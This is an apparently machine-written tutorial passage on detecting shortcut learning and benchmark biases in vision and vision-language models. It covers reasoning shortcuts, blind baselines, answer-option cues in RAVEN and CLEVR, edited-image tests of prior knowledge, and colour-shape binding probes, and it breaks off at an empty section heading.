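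Moving probability from the correct concepts to wrong ones that give the same answer leaves that answer's total probability unchanged. Reasoning shortcuts also don't need a spurious correlation, unlike the colour shortcuts in the earlier sections. Marconato and colleagues point out that reasoning shortcuts can persist even when the training data contain every possible combination of concepts.

*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) introduced rsbench, a collection of tasks for studying reasoning shortcuts. One of them, Kand-Logic, shows why randomising colours isn't always enough to reveal a shortcut. Each example consists of several pictures, each containing three objects that can have one of three shapes and one of three colours. The answer is yes if the pictures all have the same number of objects sharing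 a colour, or the same number sharing a shape. Because this rule treats colour and shape identically, a network could report every square as "red", every red object as "square", and so on for the other values, and still answer every example correctly. Its accuracy would then be the same on a confounded split as on a randomised one.

Bortolotti and colleagues scored the answers and the concepts separately and averaged the scores over ten runs. They used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. The second task is to add two digits, and training includes only pairs in which both digits are even or both are odd.

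| Model | Kand-Logic, answers | Kand-Logic, concepts | Digit sums, answers | Digit sums, concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.77 | 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| Ordinary network | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| CLIP | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.04 |

DeepProbLog applies explicit rules to the concepts using probabilities, and Logic Tensor Networks do so using fuzzy logic. The concept bottleneck model predicts named concepts and passes them to a simple classifier. It was trained with labels for some of the concepts. DeepProbLog's result on the digit sums is the clearest. It got nearly all the sums right but identified almost none of the digits correctly.

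CLIP's scores of 0.99 and 0.32 are weaker evidence. Neither CLIP nor the ordinary network outputs concepts, so Bortolotti and colleagues extracted them afterwards with a method called TCAV. They acknowledge that TCAV can add noise, so some of the low concept scores may come from the extraction.

The errors matter once the rules change. Bortolotti and colleagues tested models in rsbench's artificial driving scenes with an emergency vehicle that may cross red lights, and DeepProbLog's score on the answers fell from 0.80 to 0.62. The ordinary network's score fell further, from 0.93 to 0.47, but that network has no explicit rules to replace, so the drop is weaker evidence about its concepts.

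Later results suggest that the networks could have learned the right concepts but that their training did not require it. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) gave DeepProbLog one labelled image per concept and had it compare new images with those examples. Its concept score rose from 0.25 to 0.94 on Kand-Logic and from 0.04 to 0.96 on the digit sums. On real driving images, with 126 labelled, it rose only from 0.08 to 0.16, and the spread across runs was about as large as the score. In *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026) use the difference between concept and answer accuracy as their main test for reasoning shortcuts. Their method, which also uses one labelled image per concept, recognised 96% of the digits in the sums task, compared with 27% for an earlier method without labelled examples.

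A program in rsbench, countrss, can show whether a task permits such errors before any model is trained. It counts the ways of assigning concepts that fit all the training answers. For a rule that requires all three inputs to be true, it finds six, one for each order of the inputs, and only one of the six is intended. For a rule that requires an odd number of true inputs, it finds 24, because flipping the truth values of any two inputs also leaves the answer unchanged. With a single training example, the second rule allows 192. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) likewise traces the problem to symmetries in the rules, like those that make colour and shape interchangeable in Kand-Logic.

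The direct way to check a trained model is to score its predicted concepts against the true properties of the objects. With CLEVR scenes, a table of predicted shapes for each true colour would show whether a model labels red cubes as cylinders, even if its final answers are right. If the true properties weren't recorded, Marconato and colleagues suggest training several models and comparing their concepts. If the models disagree about an object, at least one of them is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, since networks that all learn colour more easily than shape may well make the same mistake.

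## Finding cues that nobody planted

The tests so far start from a cue that someone has already identified, such as a grey cube. In an existing benchmark, nobody may know what the cues are, or whether there are any. Researchers look for them with a **blind baseline**, a model denied the input that the task should need, such as the image. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, give the steps:

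1. Decide which part of the input to keep.
2. Cut every training and test example down to that part.
3. Train a new model from scratch on what remains of the training set.
4. Test it on what remains of the test set.

If the model beats chance on questions about images it never received, something in the questions or the answer options must predict the answers.

Chance isn't always 100% divided by the number of possible answers, because some answers may be more common than others. In one experiment in *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), three models without images answered 0 to every question in one task, scoring 51%, and 3 to every question in another, scoring 43%. A benchmark designer should know about such imbalances, but only a score above what a model would get by always giving the most common answer shows that the wording also hints at the answers.

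The auditor also has to choose what to remove. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), which introduces a Polish benchmark, leaves out the image in one test and the question in another, because the answer options alone can be enough to identify the correct answer.

### RAVEN: solving a puzzle from its answer options

RAVEN is a set of computer-generated puzzles modelled on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a human intelligence test. Each puzzle is a 3 × 3 grid of panels with the last panel missing, and the solver picks the missing panel from eight options. A solver that sees only the options should score 12.5%, the same as random guessing.

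The program that generated RAVEN made each wrong option by changing one attribute of the right answer, such as the size of its shapes, so the right answer has the most in common with the other options. If *n* of the seven wrong options differ from it in size, each of those *n* has a size that no other option has, because no two options are identical. The other 8 − *n* options, including the right answer, all have the right size. The right size is therefore the most common one unless *n* is 7, and the same holds for every other attribute. When the changes involve at least two attributes, a solver can find the right answer without using the grid by taking the most common value of each attribute. A network can learn to compare the options in this way, so a high score on RAVEN may involve no reasoning about the puzzle.

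I-RAVEN, a repaired version of RAVEN, gives each of three attributes a right and a wrong value and uses all 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations as options. Every value then appears in four options, so none of the eight stands out.

RAVEN-FAIR, another repair, starts with the right answer and adds wrong options one at a time, each made by changing one attribute of a randomly chosen existing option. This weakens the cue but may not remove it. The first wrong option is always a variant of the right answer, the second is one with probability 1/2, the third with probability 1/3, and so on. The right answer is therefore directly linked to 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/7, or about 2.6, wrong options on average, while the average across all eight options is only 1.75 links (seven links with two ends each, divided by eight). A repaired benchmark therefore needs its own blind baseline.

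### What remained in CLEVR

Johnson and colleagues designed CLEVR to have as little bias as possible. Their program rejected questions to balance the answers within each question family, a set of questions that share a template. They then compared two blind baselines, a recurrent network trained on the questions alone and a rule that always gave the most common answer for the question type.

| Type of question | Most common answer | Text-only network |
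|---|---|---|
| Whether two objects share an attribute | about 50% | about 50% |
| Whether a certain object exists | 50% | 60% |
| How many objects there are | 35% | 42% |

The balancing worked for comparisons and for questions about an object's colour, shape, size or material, but on existence questions the network gained 10 points without an image.

Johnson and colleagues suspect that question length is an unintended cue to the answer. A longer description fits fewer objects, so the answer is more likely to be no. By a rough count, 89% of random CLEVR scenes contain a cube, but only 7% contain a large red metal cube. One template can produce both questions, so even if yes and no answers are balanced across the whole family, the short questions can still have mostly yes answers and the long ones mostly no.

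CLEVR also has a cue in its images, which a text-only network cannot find. One question asks about the material of a purple cube in front of a yellow metal sphere. Only one purple cube is in the front half of that image, so a model can find it there and ignore the sphere.

To detect such questions, Johnson and colleagues changed the meaning of the spatial steps in the small program that accompanies each one, so that "in front of the sphere" returned everything in the front half of the image, wherever the sphere was. Then they ran the program again on the description of the scene. If the answer stayed the same, absolute position was enough to answer the question.

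When they excluded these questions, their best model, the one with spatial attention, did significantly worse at naming attributes. On existence questions, no model now did better than always giving the most common answer. They concluded that the models relied on absolute position. That is likely, but the remaining questions may also be harder. If both purple cubes are in the front half, they will often be closer together, which would make it harder for any model to pick the right one.

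### Training on the test set

Many newer benchmarks have only test questions, so there is no training set for a blind baseline. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, use the test questions instead. They divide the questions at random into five parts, train a language model on the text and answers of four parts, and score it on the fifth. They do this five times, holding out each part once, so every question has a score from a model that never trained on it.

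Their language model, Qwen2-7B, already has a good deal of world knowledge, so they also score it before this training. The difference shows how much it learned from patterns in the benchmark. For a multiple-choice question, the score is the probability the model assigns to the right option. For a numerical question, it depends on how close the model's answer is to the correct one.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
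|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (space and distance in videos of rooms) | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench (visual questions from templates) | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| MMStar (questions chosen because they need the image) | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| VideoMME (questions about videos) | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
| MMMU (expert knowledge in many subjects) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

The largest gains are on the two benchmarks whose questions come from templates, and some of the patterns are easy to see. Over half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench have the answer 2. When CV-Bench asks which of two objects is closer, books are the right answer in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them, while a bookcase is the right answer in none of the 42 that mention one.

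The model learned almost nothing on MMMU, yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the benchmark's multiple-choice questions correctly without the images. Brown and colleagues infer that blind success on MMMU comes mostly from what a model already knows. For the same reason, a blind test without training isn't enough. Before training, Qwen2-7B scored about the same on MMStar (24.2) as on the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench (25.5), but training added 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on the VSI-Bench questions.

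Even a model that never trains on the test answers may well train on questions from the same generator, which have the same patterns. Brown and colleagues trained a video model, LLaVA-Video-7B, on 10,000 such questions about other rooms. Its VSI-Bench score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it. Someone who saw only the first number might think the model had become much better at judging space.

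Brown and colleagues then used hand-written filters for each question type to remove the most predictable questions from VSI-Bench, 54% of the total. The trained model's score without video fell from 44.7 to 32.0, and its score with video from 57.1 to 48.7, so the gap grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing 54% at random left the gap at 12.4. But the filters removed 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction and only 2.3% of the easy ones, so scores on the old and new versions aren't comparable. Brown and colleagues did not repeat their audit on the reduced set.

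Several questions in VSI-Bench can be about the same room, so a random split may put some in the training set and others in the test set. Keeping each room's questions in the same set reduced the gain only from 17.9 to 17.0 points. The gain on CV-Bench is less stable, ranging from about 13 to 18 points across runs.

### Vision-language models without the images

A vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text, can act as its own blind baseline if the experimenter leaves out the images. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, did this with GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two versions of Gemini on six benchmarks. They define the

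mirage-score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images.

The models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. Individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical ones towards the top.

These ratios include lucky guesses. A model that scores 60% with images and 45% without them on four-option questions has a mirage-score of 75%. Random guessing would score 25%, and subtracting that from both scores lowers the ratio to 20/35, or 57%. A model that scored 60% with images and guessed at random without them would still have a mirage-score of 42%.

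Accuracy without the image also depends on the wording of the prompt. It was higher when the prompt simply asked the question, as if there were an image, than when it said that the image was missing and told the model to guess. An audit that asks for guesses may therefore miss some questions that a model can answer without the image. Accuracy also rose when the prompt named the benchmark, which suggests that the models had seen some of its questions, or similar ones, in training. A score obtained without images can reflect general knowledge, cues in the wording and remembered answers.

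Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on the public training questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, without the images. To reduce the chance that the model had memorised the test, they chose one released a year before ReXVQA. On the held-out test, it beat every frontier VLM they compared it with, and radiologists by more than 10% on average. This is the strongest of their results, because the model never had an image and probably hadn't seen the test.

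Deleting only part of the image is a much weaker test. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) reports that after random deletions from the encoded image, two VLMs lost only about 3% of their accuracy on POPE, which tests whether models claim to see absent objects. But the remaining parts of the image may still show the object, so the models could have used them to answer.

### Cues that need both the question and the image

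A benchmark can contain shortcuts even if a blind baseline fails on it. Feng and colleagues show this with a dataset of sentence pairs, in which a model has to decide how the second sentence relates to the first. They added a code word to each sentence so that the two words together gave away the answer. For example, A with B meant one answer and A with F another. A model given only one of the sentences could only guess, while a model given both could score 100% without understanding anything. CLEVR's spatial questions have a similar weakness, since the shortcut requires both the question's "purple cube" and "in front" and the front half of the image.

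In *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021) searched for combinations of question words and objects that predict the answer in VQA v2, a large set of questions that people wrote about photographs. They used an object detector to list what each photograph contains, and reduced every training example to its question words, its detected objects and its answer. A data-mining program then found the combinations that occurred about eight times or more. Each combination became a rule, such as "if the question contains *what* and *sport* and the photograph contains a racket, answer *tennis*". The team kept the rules that were right for at least 30% of the training examples they matched.

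This left about 1.12 million overlapping rules, roughly 90% of which combined words with objects. The tennis rule was right for 98% of its 667 training examples and 99% of its 291 validation examples. It fails on a photograph that includes a racket when the question is about the soccer field in the background.

Dancette and colleagues then classed 63,298 validation examples as *counterexamples*, where every matching rule gives a wrong answer, and 147,681 as *easy*, where at least one rule gives the right answer.

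| Model | All | Easy | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mined rules, combined | 42.3% | 61.1% | 0% |
| Network given only the question | 44.1% | 58.6% | 11.6% |
| UpDown | 63.5% | 76.7% | 33.9% |
| ViLBERT | 67.8% | 80.5% | 39.2% |

The rules score 0% on the counterexamples by construction. UpDown and ViLBERT, which use the image, both score more than 40 points lower on the counterexamples than on the easy examples. We can't attribute the whole drop to shortcuts, because yes and no are less common answers among the counterexamples, which makes a guess less likely to be right, and unusual scenes may be harder to recognise anyway. There is no control model here to separate these effects.

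*Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?*, by Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues (2020), tests for reliance on common answers without mining any rules. Their benchmark, GQA-OOD, sorts questions about photographs into narrow groups, such as questions about objects on walls, and keeps the groups whose answers are unevenly distributed. Within a group, an answer counts as rare if it occurs at most 1.2 times as often as the average answer. Suppose 100 questions about the colour of roses have 70 answers of red, 20 of white, 8 of pink and 2 of blue. The four answers average 25 each, so the limit is 30, and every colour except red is rare.

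The training data are unchanged, unlike in VQA-CP, which redistributes the answers between training and test. The model gets one score for frequent answers and one for rare answers, much like the aligned and conflicting accuracy in the previous section. UpDown scored 49.1% on frequent answers and 42.1% on rare ones, while LXMERT scored 57.7% and 49.8%. A text-only network scored 34.8% and 24.0%.

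Kervadec and colleagues trained UpDown on balanced and unbalanced versions of the training data to check that the rare-answer score responds to bias. Overall accuracy differed by only 0.9 points, but accuracy on rare answers differed by 3.5 points, and on the very rarest by 6.3.

They also trained a model that received the true list of objects in place of the photograph. Its accuracy hardly depended on how rare the answer was. Some of the other models' trouble with rare answers may therefore come from failing to recognise what is in the image, since a model that can't detect the colour of a rose is most likely to be right if it answers red.

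### Traces of the camera

Some cues are invisible to people. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) studies the marks that a camera or file format leaves in the pixels, for example through JPEG compression. In a large collection of captioned web photographs, pictures of football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. A vision encoder, the part of a VLM that turns an image into features, could use such marks to help distinguish the subjects.

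Their test resembles the planted-colour tests in the earlier sections. They assigned one of 22 JPEG settings to each ImageNet class. They compressed each image with its class's setting with probability *p*, and with a random setting otherwise. As *p* increased, a ResNet50 became less accurate on the original test images and more accurate on test images with the same association. It had learned to recognise classes partly by their compression. It also got better at detecting other traces, such as resizing and camera make, although nobody had tied those to the classes.

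To measure the effect on a finished encoder, Stojnić and colleagues classify a test image by finding the most similar labelled images. In one condition, only images of the right class share the test image's JPEG setting, and in the other, only images of the wrong classes do. An encoder that ignored compression would score the same in both. The difference in scores grew with *p*. Training on more varied images reduces this sensitivity, and a combination of random colour changes, blurring and greyscale conversion reduced it by a large factor.

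It is still unclear how far these traces affect existing benchmarks. The usual blind baseline can't measure this, because removing the image also removes the traces. An auditor would have to train a classifier on the compression settings and camera data alone. In rendered scenes with planted cues, a fall in accuracy may not be due to colour if the confounded and randomised images have different compression settings.

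### From a cue that works to a model that uses it

A model may not use a cue even when one exists. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), which deals with language agents, makes this point about blind baselines. A VLM could answer every question correctly by looking at the image and still have a mirage-score of 75%, if it can guess 75% of the answers from the text when the image is missing. Similarly, the 18.8 points that LLaVA-Video gained without video don't prove that its gain with video came from the text.

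Agreement with a known shortcut is better evidence. Dancette and colleagues compared the answers of UpDown and ViLBERT with those of each mined rule. One rule gives the answer "skateboarding" when the question contains *sport*, *this* and *what* and the photograph contains a skateboard. It applies to 31 validation examples and is right for 27. Both models gave the rule's answer all 31 times, including the four times it was wrong. The 27 correct answers aren't evidence that the models used the shortcut, since a model that understood the question would give them too. That leaves only the four wrong answers. The rule was also picked from more than a million because it agreed so well with the models, so some of this agreement could be luck.

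A more direct test is to change the input and see whether the answer changes. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) traces this idea to work on sentence pairs, where researchers altered one sentence to check whether a model used it. For images, the test can ask the same question about two pictures that need different answers. Many of the examples in VQA v2 were collected this way. A model that uses only the text gives the same answer for both pictures, so it can get half of the individual questions right but never both in a pair. Scoring a model by the share of pairs with two correct answers therefore gives no credit for a text-only shortcut.

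The opposite change keeps the evidence and alters the cue. *Auditing Failure Attribution* moves a cue within the record of an agent's actions and leaves the error where it was. An experimenter can similarly recolour a single cube. This doesn't work for a cue like "the answer is usually 2", which isn't part of any one question. Instead, one can train a model mostly on questions whose answer is 2, then test it and a control model on rooms with three chairs. If only the first model keeps answering 2, it is using the cue.

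## Testing pretrained vision-language models

Most tests with planted cues depend on a training set that the experimenter controls. Commercial VLMs come already trained on a vast and usually secret collection of images and text, so outsiders can't count how many of the strawberries in it were red. Nor can a tester set the association strength, train a control model, or be sure that the training images included no blue strawberries.

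The tester has to start from the finished model instead. They can infer an association from common knowledge, such as "strawberries are red", and edit an image to contradict it. They can also plant a new association through further training or through examples in the prompt, or collect images that mislead the model and work back to the cause.

### Editing familiar objects

A model that recognises a chicken can report two legs without counting them. The confounding cue is the animal's identity, and the target feature is the number of legs shown. An ordinary photograph of a chicken is an aligned image, and a picture of a three-legged chicken is a conflicting one.

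For *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) made 1,392 test images of this kind on seven subjects. For the animals, one model listed 100 well-known species, and an image generator drew each from the side and then added a leg. People checked the images and kept 91 animals: 23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five. The question was how many legs the animal has, with no hint of the usual number.

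The five models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All of them scored 100% on 66 unedited pictures. These are their average scores on the test images:

| Subject | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Animals with an extra leg | 2.12% |
| Logos with a changed element | 6.13% |
| Flags with a star or stripe added or removed | 9.25% |
| Chessboards with a piece missing or replaced | 26.25% |
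| Game boards with a row or column added or removed | 2.26% |
| Optical illusions, original and modified | 50.87% |
| Grids in which one cell breaks the pattern | 22.44% |
| Average | 17.05% |

On average, 75.70% of the models' answers matched the familiar answer. Average accuracy would be 11.4% without the illusions, which raise it because they are yes-or-no questions and half of their pictures are unmodified. On the modified illusions alone, the models scored 23.74%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so they must have been following the familiar answer.

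Vo and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on prior knowledge, and two further results support this. When asked directly whether a five-legged animal had four legs, and similar questions about the other subjects, the models were right 25.11% of the time, again well below chance. Adding the subject's name to the image, such as "Adidas" above a logo with four stripes, lowered counting accuracy by another 2 to 6 points, although the stripes were as visible as before.

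The counting test alone can't show whether a wrong answer comes from memory or poor counting. In most of the edited images, the familiar number is only one away from the right one. A model that missed the fifth leg would answer "four" even if it had learned nothing about dogs, and its mistake would count as a familiar answer. The perfect score on unedited pictures doesn't rule this out, since memory alone would produce it. A model can also make such errors without a familiar object. Vo's team invented the grids, so no model could have memorised the right number for a cell, yet 43.45% of the answers followed the pattern of the surrounding cells.

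Vo and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the output of VLM vision encoders to check whether the models could detect the extra leg. It reached 95.26% on leg counting, so the encoders' output contains information about the leg. This evidence is indirect, because the weights of the five tested models aren't public and the encoders must have come from other models.

Removing the background raised accuracy from 17.05% to 38.14% and lowered the share of familiar answers from 75.70% to 35.12%. Vo and colleagues take this as evidence that the background prompts the familiar answer. But familiar answers fell by 41 points while correct ones rose by 21, so nearly half of the lost familiar answers turned into other wrong numbers, and the models often still couldn't count when memory had less influence. Two models with special training in counting, Molmo-72B and Moondream-2B, averaged 36.02% on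 the original test images and gave the familiar answer less than half as often as the five main models. People working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%.

Accuracy rose with reasoning length to about 40%, then fell as reasoning grew longer still. Vo and colleagues attribute the decline to "overthinking", but models may also reason longest about the hardest images. An experiment that assigned different reasoning lengths to the same images could separate the two explanations.

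All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models have since replaced the five in the main test, so its 17% shouldn't be read as a current score. Vo and colleagues report similarly poor results for GPT-5 and Grok-4. *CounterCount* (2026) also examines how prior knowledge biases the way VLMs count attributes.

### Why a blue strawberry causes less trouble

Changing an object's colour gave almost the opposite result. In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) collected pictures of 575 objects with a typical colour, all on white backgrounds, and shifted each object's hue while keeping its texture and shading. They then asked two questions about each picture, such as "What color is this strawberry?" and "What color are most strawberries?" For a blue strawberry, the right answers are blue and red.

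| Model | "This", usual colour | "This", changed colour | "Most", usual colour | "Most", changed colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next-7B | 82.09% | 81.74% | 84.17% | 37.91% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.22% | 83.65% | 87.13% | 47.48% |
| Janus Pro-7B | 86.78% | 82.61% | 84.52% | 43.30% |

Changing the colour lowered accuracy by only 0.4 to 4.2 points when the question was about the object in the picture. Most of the errors were disagreements over similar hues, such as gold and orange. When the question was about most strawberries, accuracy fell by 40 to 46 points because the models often reported the colour in the picture. The "most" question is a useful control because it shows that models can also make the reverse mistake of relying on the image instead of learned associations.

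Golovanevsky and colleagues picked the new colours from those that LLaVA-Next ranked as least likely for each object. That choice should have made the test hardest for LLaVA-Next, yet its accuracy on the "this" question fell the least.

They also looked at which answer the models favoured at intermediate layers. When LLaVA-Next was given a "most" question and an image with a changed colour, its probability for the usual colour rose in the middle and later layers before the visible colour overtook it near the end. Information about the usual colour was therefore available inside the network even when the final answer didn't reflect it.

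The two studies differ in too many ways to show that VLMs count from memory but see colours accurately. A changed colour covers the whole strawberry, while an extra leg takes up a small part of the picture. The strawberries also had white backgrounds, and removing the background more than doubled accuracy in the counting test. The studies also tested different models. A better comparison would test the same model on the same objects with either their colour or their number of parts changed, each with and without a natural background.

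### Planting an association in a finished model

A tester who uses edited familiar objects can only assume how strong the association was in training, whereas the strength of a planted cue is known. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset, lets the tester set that strength. The experiment described below is a proposal, not a published study.

The choice of words matters first. A VLM already knows what a cube is, so if every cube in the new images is red, it has no need to learn a colour rule. An invented word removes this advantage. Suppose that every "dax" in the fine-tuning images is a red cube and every "wug" is a blue sphere. The words could refer to colours or shapes, and nothing the model learned earlier settles which. The steps would then be:

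1. Check that the original VLM can name the colours and shapes in single-object images.
2. Fine-tune one copy on red cubes labelled "dax" and blue spheres labelled "wug".
3. Fine-tune a control copy on the same number of images, with cubes and spheres equally often red and blue.
4. Test both copies on cubes and spheres in random colours.
5. Repeat with the colours exchanged and with other colours, so that an existing preference for one pairing can't produce the result.

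Separate scores for aligned and conflicting images distinguish four kinds of behaviour:

| Behaviour of the first copy | Aligned images | Conflicting images |
|---|---|---|
| Follows shape | 100% | 100% |
| Follows colour | 100% | 0% |
| Follows each on half of the images | 100% | 50% |
| Learned neither word and guesses | 50% | 50% |

Following colour isn't necessarily a mistake here, as with any fixed association. The control copy shows whether the model can learn a shape rule when the images require one. Adding a few blue cubes labelled "dax" to the first copy's training set would show how many counterexamples it takes to change the rule the model learns.

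Using the real word "cube" instead would test whether new training can displace an existing ability. The original VLM then serves as a second control. If the model recognises blue cubes before fine-tuning on red ones but not afterwards, the new training caused the loss. The tester should also measure recognition of blue cubes after different amounts of fine-tuning, because a model may start to follow the colour rule only after a few hundred images.

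CLEVR-CoGenT is now offered as training data for reinforcement learning of vision-language models. In its training condition, condition A, cubes and cylinders have separate sets of colours. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a model that tells cubes from cylinders by colour can receive as much reward as one that uses shape. Developers who train on condition A could test the model on condition B before and after training, using the questions about spheres as a control.

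The same design works without training if the prompt can hold several images. The tester shows four red cubes labelled "dax" and four blue spheres labelled "wug", then asks for the label of a blue cube. The control prompt has two red and two blue objects of each shape. The tester should vary the order of the examples in both prompts, since a model might repeat the last label.

A model may also ignore the examples. When Vo and colleagues added examples of altered animals, such as five-legged pumas, to the prompt, accuracy didn't improve, and some models generated text questioning whether the examples were valid. Those examples contradicted associations the models had already learned. Invented words would avoid that conflict, but the tester still needs good scores on aligned images before drawing conclusions from the conflicting ones.

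### When a colour belongs to the wrong object

A VLM can also misreport a colour without having learned a colour-shape association. In a picture of a red circle and a purple square, it may detect all four properties but connect purple with the circle. Researchers call the ability to connect properties that belong to the same object **binding**.

Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan (2026), in *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models*, built a set of images that isolates colour-shape binding. Each image contains one target, a circle or upright triangle in red, yellow or purple, among 10 to 50 other objects. Some of these objects share only the target's shape, and others share only its colour. The task is to name which of the six colour-shape combinations is present.

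Michalkiewicz and colleagues create the second image of each pair by swapping the colour, the shape or both between the target and another object. For example, a red circle and a purple square might become a purple circle and a red square. The mix of colours and shapes stays the same, so a model that only counts them would give the same answer to both images and get at least one wrong. The score is the share of the 9,366 pairs for which the model answers correctly on both images, and guessing would give 1/36, or 2.8%.

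The experiment used a vision encoder called SigLIP without training it further. SigLIP divides an image into 729 patches and produces a list of features for each. Small classifiers then predicted the target from different summaries of those patches.

| What the classifier received | Both images right |
|---|---|
| SigLIP's own summary of the image | 3.2% |
| Average of all patches | 3.5% |
| Weighted average that learned where to focus | 93.5% |
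| Only the patches covering the target | 99.3% |

When the target was alone in the image, every version scored at least 99.6%, so the encoder could represent the colour and shape. In a crowded image, the patches still contained the right combination, but averaging the patches made that combination almost impossible to recover.

The reason is mostly arithmetic. If an edit changes *M* of the *N* patches and leaves the rest alone, the average changes by

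Δ*z* ≈ (*M*/*N*) × (average change in the *M* patches).

The target is 14 pixels wide, about the width of one patch, so it touches at most four of the 729 patches, or roughly half a percent. The exchange also changes the other object in the opposite direction, so the two changes should largely cancel in the average. All the irrelevant objects still affect the average.

In a similar test with photographs, the classifiers had to name the colours of two objects of the same kind, such as the upper and the lower animal. They got both right in 2.3% of cases with the question alone, about 4% with an image-wide summary, 17.0% when the question guided the focus, and 33.0% with only the patches of the right object. Michalkiewicz and colleagues note that noisy labels and objects with several colours keep even the best score low.

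None of this measures a VLM that answers in text. Many such models pass the individual patches to the language model, which can in principle pick out the relevant ones, so the 3.5% doesn't carry over to them. The image pairs can still be used to test these models. A tester could show the VLM each image separately, ask which of the six combinations is present, and count a pair as correct only if both answers are right. Images with the target alone would show whether the VLM can recognise it.

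### Matched pairs of misleading images

*MVI-Bench* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) extends the use of pairs to more natural images. Each of its 624 pairs has a normal image and a misleading one, with the same multiple-choice question for both. The misleading images fall into six categories, none of them about colour: lookalike objects, pictures of objects, confusing materials, mirror reflections, partly hidden objects and visual illusions.

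Their measure is

sensitivity = |normal accuracy − misleading accuracy| / normal accuracy.

When the misleading images are harder, this equals the first estimate of *r* used earlier for planted cues. But because it is an absolute value, a model that did better on the misleading images would also appear sensitive.

| Model | Accuracy on misleading images | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Chat | 63.78% | 23.02% |
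| GPT-4.1 | 62.82% | 20.80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.50% | 22.00% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 57.21% | 32.38% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.13% | 42.10% |
| InternVL3-2B | 39.58% | 47.67% |
| People | 98.24% | 1.63% |

Some of these scores are lower because of how the pairs were selected. Chen and colleagues ran InternVL3-2B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B on a larger collection and discarded 165 pairs that both models had answered correctly. They then included the same two models in the final comparison. Putting the discarded pairs back would raise InternVL3-2B's accuracy on misleading images from 39.58% to about 52%. Other models would probably have answered some of the discarded pairs correctly too, but the number is unknown.

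A fall in accuracy between the two images doesn't show that the model has learned an association either. A model that mistakes a mirror image for a real object may have failed to work out the layout of the room. In tests by Chen and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 45.99% on the misleading images. Adding its own description of each image to the question made no difference, but adding GPT-4.1's description raised the score to 53.85%. This suggests that perception contributes to the errors, although GPT-4.1's descriptions may also contain some of its reasoning.

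In about 4% of cases, a model got the misleading image right and the normal one wrong. Chen and colleagues examined one case in which Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly answered that the misleading image showed two books. The model appeared to have merged two overlapping books into one and counted a receipt as the other. When they covered the receipt, the answer changed. Scoring both images together would have caught this mistake, because the model also answered "two" for the normal image, which shows one book.

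### A collection of failures with its own shortcut

SpuriVerse (2025) starts from real VLM errors that its creators attributed to misleading cues, and adds synthetic images to confirm the attribution. *Unbiased Visual Reasoning with Controlled Visual Inputs* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a SpuriVerse question that asks whether some men are assembling parts of a building. The men weren't assembling anything, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered yes, apparently because of the scaffolding and the men's clothes.

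Ye and colleagues also found that more than 60% of the correct answers among its 1,200 questions are option B. A program that always answered B would therefore score over 60% without using the image or the question. They shuffled the options once and tested the same models on the original and shuffled versions.

| Model | Original order | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 43.37% | 37.50% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, reasoning before it answers | 49.79% | 47.42% |
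| Qwen2.5-VL, fine-tuned | 38.47% | 34.84% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 39.60% | 39.76% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, reasoning before it answers | 38.47% | 38.87% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, fine-tuned | 50.16% | 40.16% |

Every model in the table did worse on the original order than the program that always answers B. The skew also distorts comparisons between the models. In the original order, fine-tuning seems to improve Llama 3.2 Vision by more than 10 points, but after shuffling the gain is only 0.4 points. The fine-tuned model probably picks B more often than the base model, which counting their answers would confirm.

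Shuffling the options once removes the skew but gives each question one fixed order. Chen and colleagues shuffle them at every query, which is better if a tester repeats each question and averages the results. A model's bias towards one letter then has less effect on the result for each question.

### Searching for associations nobody expected

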